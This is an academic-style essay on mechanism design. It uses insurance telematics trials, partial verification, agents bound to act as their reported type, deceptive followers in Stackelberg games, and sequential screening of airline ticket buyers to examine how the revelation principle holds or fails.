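If the driver's care b is below the consistent level c, he saves effort worth θ[φ(c) − φ(b)]. This saving increases without limit as θ grows, so no finite penalty is enough for all positive θ. If b is above c, the extra effort keeps his gain below u(b − c) whatever his type. A penalty of u(b − c) is then enough, so the insurer can stop paying for care above c. The proof lets θ go to infinity in both cases, but a higher θ makes the required penalty smaller for a driver who takes too much care.

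With types between 2 and 3, a finite penalty works in both directions. It has to be at least

- 3[φ(c) − φ(b)] − u(c − b) when b is below c, because the driver most tempted to slack has θ = 3;
- u(b − c) − 2[φ(b) − φ(c)] when b is above c, because the driver most tempted to do more has θ = 2.

No penalty is necessary where a formula gives a negative number. Under the schedule u₂(a) = a, a driver with θ = 3 whose trial care was 3 should choose 1.5 later, but he gains 0.375 by choosing 1 instead. No other mismatch after trial care between 2 and 3 gains a driver more. A flat fine of 0.375, alongside a trial reward of 18, keeps all these drivers on the curve.

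The fine grows quickly if the insurer allows for worse drivers.

| Highest possible θ | Fine needed after trial care of 3 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 108 |

But a driver with θ = 100 would never show care of 3, because he would bear an inconvenience of 450 for a trial reward of 18. Proposition 4 requires consistency after any trial care from any type, and the infinite penalty comes from combinations that no sensible driver would choose.

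### How drivers behave during and after monitoring

No insurer in these studies runs a consistency check of this kind, but several of the studies followed drivers after the reward ended. Jin and Vasserman could not observe driving after the trial, so they used claims instead. Their data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that a fully monitored six months would reduce claims by about 30%. Claims were 23% lower during the actual monitored period, when drivers used the device for an average of 142 days. Claims rose as soon as the device was removed, then followed the same trend as everyone else's. Because the customers were new, Jin and Vasserman had no record of their claims before the trial. Their estimate therefore measures how much less careful drivers became after monitoring, but it cannot show whether they remained more careful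 than before the trial.

*A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) is the technical report on the trial that Penn Medicine described. A phone app recorded 1,449 drivers for a six-week baseline period before the feedback and rewards began, then during the programme and afterwards. Compared with a control group that the app only recorded, the three groups with feedback and a reward sped 11–13% less, braked hard 16–21% less and accelerated rapidly 16–25% less. In the follow-up weeks, some of the differences for individual behaviours were no longer statistically significant.

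Ebert and colleagues think this should lessen the worry that discounts go to risky drivers who behave only while someone is watching. The study's design only partly supports that view. According to the full report from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), participants received $5 a week for keeping the app running during the follow-up, and they had no later premium at stake. A driver like Omar, who takes care in the trial to win a better rate and then relaxes out of sight, would have had no rate to win in this study and would still have been monitored during the follow-up.

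The advertisements did not mention the performance bonus, so drivers did not know during the baseline weeks that their driving would earn them money. This helps produce a truthful first reading, but an insurer who has to publish her pricing rules cannot easily do the same.

The year-long car rental experiment in *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* is closer to the insurer's problem of telling drivers apart. Riskier drivers changed their driving more under monitoring. Most kept part of the change after the device was switched off, but some drove worse than before.

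The smooth schedule u₂(a) = a predicts the opposite pattern. A driver with θ = 2 raises his trial care by a third, from 3 to 4, and one with θ = 3 raises his by an eighth, from 2 to 2.25. A schedule with a step produces the observed pattern, since only the worse drivers have to take more care to reach it. The rental drivers may also have been reacting to being watched and not to any later price, in which case neither schedule explains their behaviour.

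Drivers may not respond to a distant reward. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* reports a randomised trial among customers of a large car insurer. Neither a delayed reward like those in insurance programmes nor weekly feedback comparing drivers with others reduced handheld phone use, but the two together reduced it by 15%. Jin and Vasserman's drivers had both a delayed reward and feedback, which came from a device that beeped at punishable behaviour and from trip statistics the insurer posted online. But they could not have calculated how much to exaggerate, because the insurer did not tell them exactly how driving translated into discounts. The formula a³/18 assumes a driver who knows the schedule and makes that calculation. For real drivers, the right charge is probably smaller and has to be estimated from data.

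### Noise, exit and an unknown cost

An infinite penalty for any deviation from an exact curve is useless if the insurer measures care with any error, because her readings would almost never fall on the curve and she would punish almost everyone. In Jin and Vasserman's model, the monitoring score is a noisy signal of the driver's risk.

Measurement error does much less damage to the charge along the curve. Suppose the trial reading has an error with mean zero and variance σ² that does not depend on how the driver behaves. The charge a³/18, applied to the reading, then averages a³/18 + σ²a/6, plus a constant. The driver responds as if the insurer had cut his trial incentive by σ²/6, which is about 0.04 when the error's standard deviation is half a unit of care. The insurer can undo this by paying σ²/6 more per unit, and she needs to know only the variance to do so. The error also moves his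 later incentive up and down, but under u₂(a) = a this adds the same amount to his average payoff whatever care he takes.

Caillaud, Guesnerie and Rey (1992), in *Noisy Observation in Adverse Selection Models*, found that if a reward schedule linear in the observed action can implement a given mechanism, it does so under any noise that averages zero. With a quadratic schedule, the principal needs to know only the variance of the noise.

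A quadratic fine for inconsistency would therefore still work if the later reading is noisy. If the fine is k(a₂ − c)², noise adds kσ² to it on average, which the insurer can refund. But a fine of this shape is almost flat near the curve, so it never brings the driver all the way to the curve. A driver with θ = 3 who has shown care of 3 would like to take later care of 1 and should take 1.5. With k = 1 he takes 1.2, and with k = 10 he takes about 1.43.

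The insurer also has to be able to collect penalties. Customers in Jin and Vasserman's data could leave at every renewal, and 5–20% did. Rival insurers could not see the monitoring score, so a driver facing a large penalty could escape it by switching. Drivers who quit monitoring after a two-month grace period got the maximum surcharge, which was limited. But the average customer passed up $284 a year in savings by not moving to a cheaper insurer, which suggests that moderate penalties would not drive everyone away.

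The insurer can still use the charge when drivers are free to leave if she collects it at renewal. Under u₂(a) = a, a driver with θ = 2 chooses care of 3 in the trial whether he plans to leave or stay, so the insurer gets the same correct reading in either case. He gets 9 if he leaves and 9.75 if he stays. If she deducted the a³/18 from the trial payment instead, a driver who planned to leave would pay it without getting the later incentive, and he would choose care of only about 2.49. Collecting at renewal also means that nobody has to pay the insurer during the trial. Collecting at the end of the second stage would not work if a driver could use his better rate for six months and then leave without paying.

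Observing the second action also burdens customers. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer dislikes being monitored as much as losing $93, and only 10–20% of new customers completed even one period. A consistency check would keep the device in the car for longer, but it would also keep drivers careful for longer. Jin and Vasserman attribute 64% of the programme's total benefit to safer driving under monitoring. When u₂ never falls, safer driving is a better reason to continue monitoring than the consistency check.

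The insurer must know φ to draw the curve. Suppose she believes that φ(a) = a²/2, but the true inconvenience is a³/3. A truthful driver with θ = 2 chooses a care level of about 1.73 in the trial and about 0.93 afterwards, when the incentive is 1.73. The insurer infers a θ of 3.46 from the trial, so she expects a care level of 0.5 afterwards. The level she observes implies a θ of 1.86 instead, so she punishes him for lying even though he was truthful.

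Habits cause the same problem even when the insurer has φ right. Suppose a driver with θ = 3 plays truthfully in the trial and chooses a care level of 2. The practice makes careful driving easier, so his θ falls to 2.5. At the later incentive of 2 he would choose a care level of 0.8, but the curve allows only 0.67. To enforce consistency, the insurer would have to fine him for driving more safely than she expected.

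## Agents who must act as the type they reported

Suppose an insurer could make every driver behave as the type he reported for as long as the contract lasted. A driver could still lie about his type, but the lie would restrict his later behavior. A principal can then sometimes do better by letting agents lie than by using any mechanism that induces truthful reports.

### Claims that only some types can make

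The simplest restriction limits what an agent can claim. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) studied agents whose true type determines which messages they can send, and characterised the cases in which the revelation principle still holds.

Suppose the insurer asks drivers whether their yearly mileage is high, medium or low. She checks odometers only roughly, so a driver can understate his mileage by one band, but she rejects any other false claim. Every driver wants a discount, and the insurer wants to give one to those with medium or low mileage.

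| True mileage | Possible claims | Discount for "low" only | Discount for "medium" and "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | high, medium | no | yes, by claiming "medium" |
| Medium | medium, low | yes, by claiming "low" | yes |
| Low | low | yes | yes |

The principal gets the outcome she wants by giving the discount only to drivers who report "low" and letting medium drivers lie to get it. No truthful mechanism achieves this, because it would have to give the discount to drivers who report "medium", and high drivers would then report "medium" too.

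The proof by simulation fails because it can treat an agent as if he had made a claim that he could not have made. Suppose the insurer treats anyone who says "medium" as if he had said "low", since a medium driver would have said "low". A high driver, who can say "medium" but not "low", would then also be treated as if he had said "low".

The *nested range condition* rules this out. It requires that if type θ can claim to be θ′, then θ can also make every claim that θ′ can make. Type θ could then have made for himself any claim the principal makes on behalf of someone who reports θ′, so the standard proof of the revelation principle works again. The mileage bands violate the condition because high can claim medium and medium can claim low, but high cannot claim low.

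Many natural restrictions on misreporting meet the nesting condition. If a driver can hide documents but not forge them, anyone who can pass for a driver with two documents can also pass for a driver with one of those two. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, mentions another nested restriction, in which buyers in an online market can pretend to arrive later than they did but not earlier. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) gives a short proof for rules that accept or reject applicants, and uses a three-type example structured like the mileage bands to show that the proof depends on the condition.

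Without the condition, the principal also can't limit her search to honest mechanisms, and she has to consider which types should tell which lies. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding her best mechanism is then NP-hard, even if there are only two outcomes and all types have the same preferences.

### Asking first and checking afterwards

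In the mileage example, the insurer can get honest reports by first asking each driver for his mileage band without checking the answer. She then tells him which claim to submit for checking. Drivers who answered "medium" have to submit "low", and anyone who doesn't submit the requested claim gets no discount. A high driver who answers "medium" cannot then submit "low", so he gains nothing by lying.

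Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, show that a single round is enough, and an extended revelation principle holds, if agents can send any combination of the messages available to them. Each medium driver would submit both "medium" and "low", which no high driver can do. If agents cannot combine messages freely, one round may not be enough, and the principal then needs a sequence like the one above, with a punishment for agents who do not comply.

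According to Kephart, Roland Strausz proposed in 2016 to count the requested proof as part of the outcome that the principal imposes. The only report is then the free one at the start, and the revelation principle holds in its usual form. Kephart accepts this but finds it of little use for designing mechanisms, because the principal still has to work out which proof to request from each type, which was the hard part of the original problem.

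### When a false claim has a price

Lying is often possible but costly to the agent. Kephart writes c(θ, θ′) for the cost to type θ of passing for θ′, with c(θ, θ) = 0. In ordinary mechanism design all these costs are zero, while in the mileage bands example each is either zero or infinite.

In Kephart's example, Pam wants to sell Beth a crate of produce, which may be fresh, decent or rotten. A sale is worth 20 to Pam. With dyes and scents, she can make decent produce look fresh for 10, rotten produce look decent for 10, and rotten produce look fresh for 30. Beth wants to accept everything except rotten produce. If she accepts crates that look decent, Pam will spend 10 to make a rotten one look decent and come out 10 ahead. So Beth should accept only crates that look fresh. Pam then makes her decent produce look fresh and sells it, but doesn't disguise rotten produce, because 30 is more than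 the sale is worth.

In Kephart's example, Beth can only accept or reject a crate. If she could also change the price, she could pay 10 less for crates that look decent than for crates that look fresh. Pam would then have no reason to dye either rotten or decent produce. She would make the same 10 on a decent crate as before, while Beth would save 10. The cost of dyeing had worked like a payment from Pam, as exaggeration did in the trial, but nobody received the money.

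This replacement does not always work. Suppose an old mechanism led type θ′ to send some signal s. In the honest version he is spared the cost c(θ′, s), and the principal deducts the same amount from his payment. If type θ now falsely claims to be θ′, he bears c(θ, θ′) plus the deduction, whereas in the old mechanism he would have had to bear c(θ, s) for the same outcome. He gains nothing by the lie if

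c(θ, s) ≤ c(θ, θ′) + c(θ′, s).

If this inequality holds for all types and signals, the principal can replace any mechanism with an honest one that gives every type the same outcome and the same net payoff. When every cost is zero or infinite, the inequality reduces to the nested range condition. Pam's costs violate the inequality, since 30 is more than 10 + 10. The price cut worked only because a sale was worth no more than 20 to her. If a sale were worth 25, Beth's rule of accepting only fresh-looking crates would still work, but with a price cut of 10 Pam would make 5 by passing off rotten produce as decent.

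The trial fails this test as well. At an incentive of 6, a driver with θ = 3 loses 1.5 by imitating θ = 2. He would lose only 0.24 by imitating θ = 2.5, and a driver with θ = 2.5 would lose 0.45 by imitating θ = 2, for a total of 0.69. A big lie lowers the payoff by more than the small lies that add up to it, for the same reason that small exaggerations lowered it by almost nothing.

The inequality is sufficient but not always necessary. Kephart derives necessary and sufficient conditions, which depend on whether the new mechanism may change the payments and the agent's payoff. The journal version (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) also covers signals that do not correspond to types, such as years of education.

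*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a version of the revelation principle for contracts with several stages, where an agent can make only certain reports at each stage. The result holds as long as these limits respect what the principal can verify. Its incentive conditions must account for an agent who makes a false report and then chooses a different private action, the combination that made the driver's lie profitable in the claims example. An agent who has to act as the type he reported cannot do both.

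### Free and bound agents

An agent is *free* if he can do anything after his report, and *bound* if he has to do what would be best for the type he claimed, given what he knows at that point. A bound agent can still lie about his type. Some authors call him "credible" because his actions are always consistent with his claim.

The difference matters most when the principal has information to trade. Suppose she knows a hidden fact, the *state* ω, which affects what the agent should do. After he reports his type, she recommends an action that depends on the state. Let p(a, ω; θ) be the probability that the state is ω and she recommends a after the report θ, and let V(a, ω; θ) be the payoff of type θ. A free agent is honest and obedient if, for all θ and θ′,

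Σ p(a, ω; θ) V(a, ω; θ) ≥ Σₐ maxᵇ Σ_ω p(a, ω; θ′) V(b, ω; θ).

The sum on the left runs over all a and ω. On the right, the liar learns something from each recommendation a and then picks his own best action b. A bound agent has to satisfy two weaker conditions. The first compares honesty with a lie that he then acts out:

Σ p(a, ω; θ) V(a, ω; θ) ≥ Σ p(a, ω; θ′) V(a, ω; θ).

The second says that each recommended action is best for the type that receives it after an honest report:

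Σ_ω p(a, ω; θ) V(a, ω; θ) ≥ Σ_ω p(a, ω; θ) V(b, ω; θ) for all a and b.

In the claims example, a fee of 15 failed because a driver with θ = 3 could answer "2" and then take care 4. If he had to act as the type he reported, he would have to take care 6 after that answer. He would then get 3, which is less than the 6 he gets by answering truthfully, so the fee of 15 would work.

Any mechanism that keeps a free agent honest and obedient also satisfies the two conditions for a bound one. By the revelation principle, no mechanism for free agents does better than the best honest one. So a principal who commits to her whole plan in advance does at least as well with bound agents as with free ones.

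### A lie that the principal wants

Suppose one of two roads, north or south, is icy. Each is equally likely to be the icy one, and only the insurer knows which it is. Drivers are either cautious or hurried. A cautious driver always prefers to drive slowly and prefers the clear road. The payoffs of a hurried driver are as follows.

| Hurried driver | Clear road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 3 | −2 |
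| Drives slowly | 2 | −3 |

The insurer gets a payoff of 1 if a driver goes slowly and 0 if he goes fast. If a driver must act as the type he reported, then he has to drive slowly after saying he is cautious.

If everyone reports honestly, the hurried drivers drive fast whatever she tells them, so her payoff is the share of cautious drivers, or 1/4 if one driver in four is cautious.

The insurer can do much better by telling only those who say "cautious" which road is clear. A hurried driver who admits to being hurried has to guess the road, drives fast, and gets 0.5 on average. If he says "cautious", he learns which road is clear but has to drive slowly, and he gets 2. So everyone says "cautious" and drives slowly, and the insurer's payoff is 1. The rarer cautious drivers are, the larger the ratio of this payoff to her payoff from the best honest mechanism, and the ratio has no upper limit.

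If drivers were free to act as they liked, the plan would fail, because a hurried driver would say "cautious", learn which road was clear, and drive fast for a payoff of 3. When drivers must act as the type they reported, a hurried driver who says "cautious" gets the information but has to drive slowly. The insurer cannot get the same result with honest reports, because a driver who said "hurried" could take the same information and still drive fast.

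The principal can find her best honest mechanism by linear programming, but finding the best mechanism that allows lies is NP-hard. She must choose which types to persuade to imitate which others, and information that persuades one type to tell a useful lie may deter another. Her problem can therefore amount to finding the largest group of types she can persuade together, which is as hard as finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked. With n types, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee her a share of the best payoff much above 1/(n − 1), even with only two states.

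### A signal before the report

The insurer can also reveal information before she asks. Suppose there is now a third state, a storm on both roads, and all three states are equally likely. In a storm, a hurried driver gets 0 if he drives fast and −10 if he drives slowly and is still on the road when it hits. Half of drivers are hurried.

If the insurer asks for the type first, a hurried driver will not say "cautious", whatever information she promises him. Even if she then told him everything, he would have to drive slowly in all three states, for an average of (2 + 2 − 10)/3 = −2. If he admits that he is hurried and drives fast on either road, he gets (3 − 2 + 0)/3 = 1/3. He is therefore honest under any such mechanism, and her payoff is at most 1/2.

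Now suppose she first announces whether there will be a storm. If she announces no storm, the situation is the same as before, and everyone says "cautious" and drives slowly. This happens two times in three, so she gets at least 2/3. The cautious drivers also drive slowly in a storm, which brings her total to 5/6.

The early announcement works because the hurried driver was willing to promise slow driving in two of the states but not in the third. Separating out the storm lets the insurer ask for the promise only when the driver is willing to make it.

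*Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) has a similar sequence in a model where the principal herself chooses the outcome and the agent can learn which rule he faces. With a single agent, the paper's mechanisms achieve exactly what the principal could achieve by first disclosing information about the state in the same way to every type, then offering a truthful direct mechanism that depends on what she disclosed.

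### Four steps are enough

The best early signal may differ by type, so the insurer may want to ask the driver which one he would like. This question concerns how the conversation should go, and his answer must leave him free to claim any type afterwards. The full mechanism has four steps.

1. The driver chooses one of several options, without binding himself to anything.
2. The insurer sends a signal that depends on his choice and on the state.
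3. The driver claims a type, and this claim binds him.
4. The insurer sends a second signal, and the driver does what is best for the type he claimed.

In some cases this does strictly better than any mechanism that starts with the signal. Making the conversation longer does not improve on it, as long as every binding question asks for the driver's whole type at once.

The proof resembles that of the revelation principle. The insurer starts with any longer mechanism, makes one copy for each type, and lets the driver pick a copy. The copies are identical, so picking the one labelled with his own type is optimal for him. In each copy, the insurer needs to consider only the behaviour of the type on the label, so she can answer the non-binding questions for him and remove them. She then merges signals that directly follow one another. Finally, she merges signals that lead to the same response,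 which turns the signal in step 2 into a recommendation of which type to claim and the signal in step 4 into a recommendation of what to do. Each merge gives the driver less information, so he cannot find a better plan than the one he already had.

The driver is then honest in step 1 and obedient in the later steps, although the claim he is told to make in step 3 may be false. This is Myerson's arrangement, with the binding claim replacing the hidden action. The applicant in Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, who submits whichever score the designer recommends, is in the same position.

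The extra steps also make the insurer's problem easier to solve. Finding the best mechanism with only the binding claim and the final signal is NP-hard, and adding only the early signal does not help. With all four steps, the problem is a linear programme again. The first step sorts the drivers by true type, so the insurer can recommend different claims to different types, with any probabilities, instead of making an all-or-nothing choice about which types imitate which.

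### Denying one type at a time

A principal can also ask a binding question about only part of an agent's type. In the earlier example of two roads without storms, suppose all the drivers are hurried. The insurer's form still allows two other answers, "I always drive slowly on the north road" and "I always drive slowly on the south road".

If the principal asks for the whole type in one question, no driver will promise to drive slowly on either road, whatever he knows by then about the ice, and her payoff is 0. On each road, the driver's payoff is always 1 higher if he says "hurried" and drives fast than if he promises to drive slowly.

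Instead, the insurer can first ask "Are you hurried?" and tell drivers who say "yes" nothing more. Drivers who say "no" learn which road is clear and must then choose one of the two remaining answers. A hurried driver expects 0.5 if he says "yes". If he says "no" and learns, for example, that the north road is clear, he promises to drive slowly on it and gets 2. He would want to drive fast once he knows which road is clear, but by then he has already said he isn't hurried. The insurer gets 1.

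With partial questions of this sort, the best mechanism sometimes needs a number of rounds that grows in proportion to the number of states, and a number of that order is always enough. The linear programme for four steps does not carry over to these longer conversations, because the number of possible paths through a conversation can grow exponentially with its length.

### When the agent uses consistency against the principal

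The insurer gained from false claims because she had decided in advance what to offer for each one. A principal who instead learns the agent's type from his behaviour, and then chooses her best response to that type, can lose badly to the same kind of consistent liar. The poacher cut the security agency's payoff against him from 1/2 to 0 by always responding as the other type.

Gan and colleagues (2019) also work out the agency's best reply. It keeps both patrol plans, the three-quarters split for the first type and the even split for the second. Under the even split, the second type is indifferent between the two areas, and the agency gets him to attack area 2 instead of area 1, for instance by patrolling area 1 very slightly more. This lowers the agency's payoff against him by 0.005. But a poacher of the first type who imitates him now has to attack area 2, where he gets −1/3 on average,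 so he prefers to report his type honestly. The agency's average payoff rises from 0 to just under 1/4.

The remedy depends on the imitator being bound to act as the type he reported. An unbound poacher would claim to be the second type and still attack area 1. Having to act consistently makes a bound poacher's lie convincing, but it also lets the agency make the lie unprofitable, provided the agency plans for it before it starts to learn.

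Gan and colleagues construct a game in which a leader who could get 0.5 by planning for the follower's lie may otherwise get a payoff arbitrarily close to zero. In another of their examples, the lie helps both players. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, and the leader commits to a move before the follower responds. Normally both defect and get −2. If the follower reports being a type that prefers mutual cooperation, and must then act as that type, both cooperate and get −1.

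The agency had a short list of possible poachers, but *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets the follower imitate any preferences at all. In one of its games, the leader gets 1 if she and the follower both play their first moves, and 0 otherwise. The follower's second move always gives him α, and his first gives him 1 if she plays her second move and 0 if she plays her first. She does best by playing her first move with probability 1 − α, the highest probability that still keeps him on his first move. If α is 0.1, she gets 0.9 and he gets 0.1. If he responds as though his second move gave him 1, she can keep him on his first move only by never playing her first move, in which case he gets 1 and she gets 0.

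In general, the follower can bring about any outcome that leaves the leader with at least her *maximin payoff*, the most she can guarantee herself without knowing anything about him. He does this by appearing to prefer whatever hurts her whenever she tries something else.

Birmpas and colleagues show that a leader gains nothing by checking whether the responses of a follower who may be faking his preferences fit a single set of preferences. Any outcome the follower could bring about with arbitrary responses, he can also bring about with responses that fit some set of preferences perfectly, and he can calculate those preferences quickly.

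## Private information that arrives between stages

In the examples so far, every driver knew his type θ when he signed. If a driver's commute changes between the trial and the renewal, the insurer can no longer simulate his behaviour from his first report alone, and she has to ask him again.

### Selling a ticket before the traveller knows its value

When an airline sells tickets early, its customers may not yet know how much they will want to fly. Courty and Li (1998), in *Sequential Screening*, study a seller who sorts customers twice, first by the contract they choose and then by what they do once they know how much they want the good.

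In their opening example, half of all potential buyers are leisure travellers, who value a ticket at $600 for certain. The other half are business travellers, who are equally likely to value it at $1,000 or at nothing and learn which only shortly before departure. Flying one more person costs almost nothing. If the airline waits until all buyers know their values, its best price is $600, three quarters of them buy, and it earns about $450 per potential buyer. If it sells early, it can offer a $600 ticket with no refund and a $1,000 ticket with a full refund. Leisure travellers buy the cheaper ticket. Business travellers would lose $100 on average on that ticket, so they buy the refundable one. The airline now earns about $550 per potential buyer.

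With the proportions of travellers that Courty and Li state, the gain in profit is 22%. They report a gain of a third, from almost $600 to almost $800 per traveller. Those figures would be right if half of the people who actually fly were business travellers.

The same method works when values are more spread out. In this example, one third of the buyers are leisure travellers, with values spread evenly between 1 and 2. The other two thirds are business travellers, with values spread evenly over the ranges 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. The airline pays 1 per seat and offers two tickets, one for 1.5 without a refund and one for 1.75 with a refund of 1. The average payoffs at booking are as follows.

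| | 1.5, no refund | 1.75, refund of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure traveller | 0 | −0.25 |
| Business traveller | 0 | 0 |

A leisure traveller always values the seat at 1 or more, so he would pay 0.25 extra for a refund that is useless to him. A business traveller takes the refund half of the time and flies the other half with an average value of 2.5, so the refundable ticket is worth (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75 to him. He is indifferent between the tickets, but the airline can make him prefer the refundable one by charging slightly less than 1.75 for it.

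The airline earns 0.5 from each leisure traveller and 0.75 from each business traveller, on whom it spends 1 either as a refund or as the cost of his seat. Its average profit is 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 2/3. No contract that travellers are free to refuse could earn more, because 2/3 is the entire gain from flying everyone whose value exceeds the cost.

If the airline sold only at the last minute, buyers' values would be spread evenly from 0 to 3. Its best price would be 2, one buyer in three would pay it, and the profit would be 1/3. If it asked only at booking, it would have to decide who flies without knowing anyone's value. A seat is worth 1.5 on average to each group at that point, so the airline could earn at most 0.5. It has to ask at both stages to earn 2/3.

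Travellers may regret their choice later. A business traveller who ends up flying could have had the same seat for 0.25 less, and one who stays at home has paid 0.75 for nothing. But they had no reason to choose differently given what they knew at the time.

In these examples, everyone who should fly does. In general, Courty and Li find that the best menu gives business travellers a refund equal to the cost of the seat, so that they fly exactly when their value exceeds it, and distorts leisure travellers' choice to make their ticket less attractive to business travellers. If business travellers differ mainly in being less certain of their plans, the leisure refund can be below cost, so that some leisure travellers fly when their seat costs more than it is worth to them. In the version published in 2000, they add that the best contract depends on how much a customer's early knowledge reveals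 about his eventual value, not on uncertainty that affects all customers alike.

The gain may be smaller in practice. Ghili's *An Empirical Analysis of Sequential Screening* uses a pricing experiment at an Indian low-cost airline to estimate how buyers' uncertainty resolves over time. The estimates imply that the airline should commit to a 10% discount for choosing a seat early.

### A report at every stage

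In the direct mechanism for a contract of this kind, the agent reports at each stage what he has just learned. The airline asks each buyer which group he belongs to when he books, and what his value is before departure. A buyer who answers "business" pays 1.75, then gets a seat if he reports a value above 1 and a refund of 1 otherwise.

The proof is the same as for a single stage, except that at each stage the principal uses all the agent's reports so far to send the message that an agent with that history would have sent in the original contract. Any plan of lies, at one stage or several, corresponds to a strategy the agent could have used in the original contract without gaining by it, so reporting honestly at every stage is optimal.

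For two stages, let θ₁ be what the agent knows on the first day and θ₂ what he learns later. Let x(θ₁, θ₂) be the outcome, including payments, and V his payoff. Honesty is the best plan if, for every true θ₁ and every first report θ₁′,

E[V(x(θ₁, θ₂); θ₁, θ₂)] ≥ E[maxᵣ V(x(θ₁′, r); θ₁, θ₂)],

where r is the second report and E averages over θ₂ given the true θ₁. The maximum is inside the average because the agent chooses his second report after he has learned θ₂. The condition has the same form as the one for an agent who lies and then disobeys, with the second report in the place of the hidden action.

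An agent who might learn any of ten things, and can report any of the ten, has ten billion reporting plans after each first lie. The principal can avoid checking them all by setting a ceiling on what a liar could get for each thing he might learn. She compares each ceiling with his payoff from each of the ten reports, which takes 100 comparisons, and then compares the average ceiling with his payoff from honesty. Doepke and Townsend (2004), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Hidden Income and Hidden Actions*, use bounds on what agents can get off the equilibrium path to compute the best contract when both income and actions are hidden, a problem that would otherwise be too large to solve.

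### What a liar reports next

The proof shows that honesty is the best plan from the start, so an agent who has been honest so far should continue to be. It does not cover an agent who has already lied, because the principal is then simulating the later behaviour of the type the agent falsely reported.

A leisure traveller answered "business" when he booked. He now values the seat at 1.4, which is more than the refund, so he wants to fly. He cannot report 1.4, because a business traveller's value is never between 1 and 2. He has to lie again and report a value that a business traveller could have, such as 2.5, and the airline gives him the seat.

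The airline has to allow for this second lie when it sets its prices. If it assumed that he would keep behaving like a business traveller, it would expect him to take the refund half the time and lose 0.5 on average from his first lie. He actually flies every time and loses only 0.25.

A buyer can also offset an early misreport with a later one. Guo, He and Liu (2022), in *Learning by Consuming*, model a buyer who starts with a rough estimate v₁ of a good's value to him, tries some of it, and learns a correction v₂. His true value is v₁ + v₂, and the seller asks him to report each part as he learns it. A buyer who has overstated v₁ by 0.2 will understate v₂ by 0.2, so the seller gets the correct total. The first misreport still affects the price he pays, but he makes the same decision about the rest of the good as if the seller had asked for the total.

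### Asking twice about the same thing

If the type never changes, a principal cannot catch liars by asking for it again, because they can repeat the lie. In the claims example with a fee of 15, a driver with θ = 3 gets 6 if he is honest and 9 if he answers "2" and then takes care 4. If the insurer asks for θ again at renewal and charges 100 to anyone whose answers differ, the driver answers "2" both times and still gets 9.

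The extra question can even mislead the insurer. If she checks her contract only against drivers who lie once, she will find that a single lie leaves a driver with θ = 3 at −91 and wrongly conclude that everyone will be honest.

Pavan and colleagues show that the payoff from a fixed reporting plan can jump as the agent's type changes, which the usual proof of the envelope formula does not allow. In their example, a buyer's value is the same in both periods, and the seller gives him the good for 1/2 only if he reports the same value twice and it is at least 1/2. If he plans to report 0.8 first and the truth second, he gets 0.3 when his value is 0.8 and nothing when it is 0.79. They avoid this problem by describing later information as a series of shocks that are independent of the first type, and by having the agent report the shocks. A change in his first type then no longer changes what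 he has to report later.

### Giving the liar a chance to confess

Townsend's *Information constrained insurance* (1988) showed how revelation-principle methods can handle private information that several parties receive over several periods. These methods can also make truthful reporting optimal after a lie if the principal asks the agent at every stage to report his whole history, not only his latest information, because an agent who has lied can then correct himself.

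An agent who lied earlier will still tell the truth now. The argument again starts from an old contract in which the agent's strategy is best at every point, including after messages he was not expected to send. In the new contract, he reports his history at each stage, and the principal sends the message that an agent with that history would send next under the old contract, given the messages she has already sent on his behalf. If his early reports were false, those include messages he would not normally have sent. But his old strategy is best even after those messages, and telling the truth now ensures that the principal follows it.

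The airline can offer this at no cost by accepting any value between 0 and 3 from a traveller who said "business". The man with a value of 1.4 then reports it and gets his seat, even though his answer reveals that he lied earlier. He reports truthfully only because the airline has committed not to act on the lie. If it cancelled the tickets of people caught this way, they would go back to reporting 2.5, and the airline would learn no more than before.

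### When honesty after a lie comes for free

Pavan and colleagues call a strategy *strongly truthful* if the agent reports honestly at every stage, even if he has lied before. In some settings, he can do this without repeating his history.

An environment is *Markov* if the agent's payoff at each stage, and the probabilities of what he will learn next, can depend on his current type and past decisions but not on his earlier types. An agent who has lied is then in the same position as an honest agent who made the same reports and now has the same type. The honest agent does best by reporting his current type truthfully, so the liar does too.

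This argument works only if an honest agent could be in the liar's position. In the contract with the charge of 100, no driver who honestly answered "2" ever has θ = 3 at renewal, so the liar has no honest counterpart. If types sometimes changed, honest drivers whose θ had risen from 2 to 3 would hide the change to avoid the charge. The insurer would then notice that the contract did not induce honesty even among drivers who had never lied.

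To confirm that honesty is best after every history, the principal has to check only *one-stage deviations*, in which the agent lies once and is honest from then on. In any plan with several lies, the last lie is a one-stage deviation from that stage on, so the agent loses nothing by dropping it. The same reasoning then removes the lie before it, and so on back to the start. With infinitely many stages there may be no last lie, and the standard theorem does not apply because the payments can grow without limit. Pavan and colleagues prove a version for this case by limiting how fast the expected types can grow.

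### A driver who has to lie twice

The shortcut fails if an earlier type still matters. Some drivers find careful driving easy on motorways and hard in town, and others find the reverse. On the first day, the insurer asks each driver which roads he finds easy. Before the renewal, each driver learns whether his new job will take him along motorways or through town, which are equally likely, and the insurer asks him about that too. She wants to give a contract with strong incentives to drivers whose new route suits them and a basic contract to the rest. The strong contract is worth 4 to a driver on roads he finds easy and −4 on roads he finds hard, and the basic one is worth 0.

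The payoffs of a driver who finds motorways easy are as follows.

| First report | Second report | New route: motorway | New route: town | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Motorways are easy" | honest | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| "Town is easy" | honest | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| "Town is easy" | the opposite of the truth | 4 | 0 | 2 |

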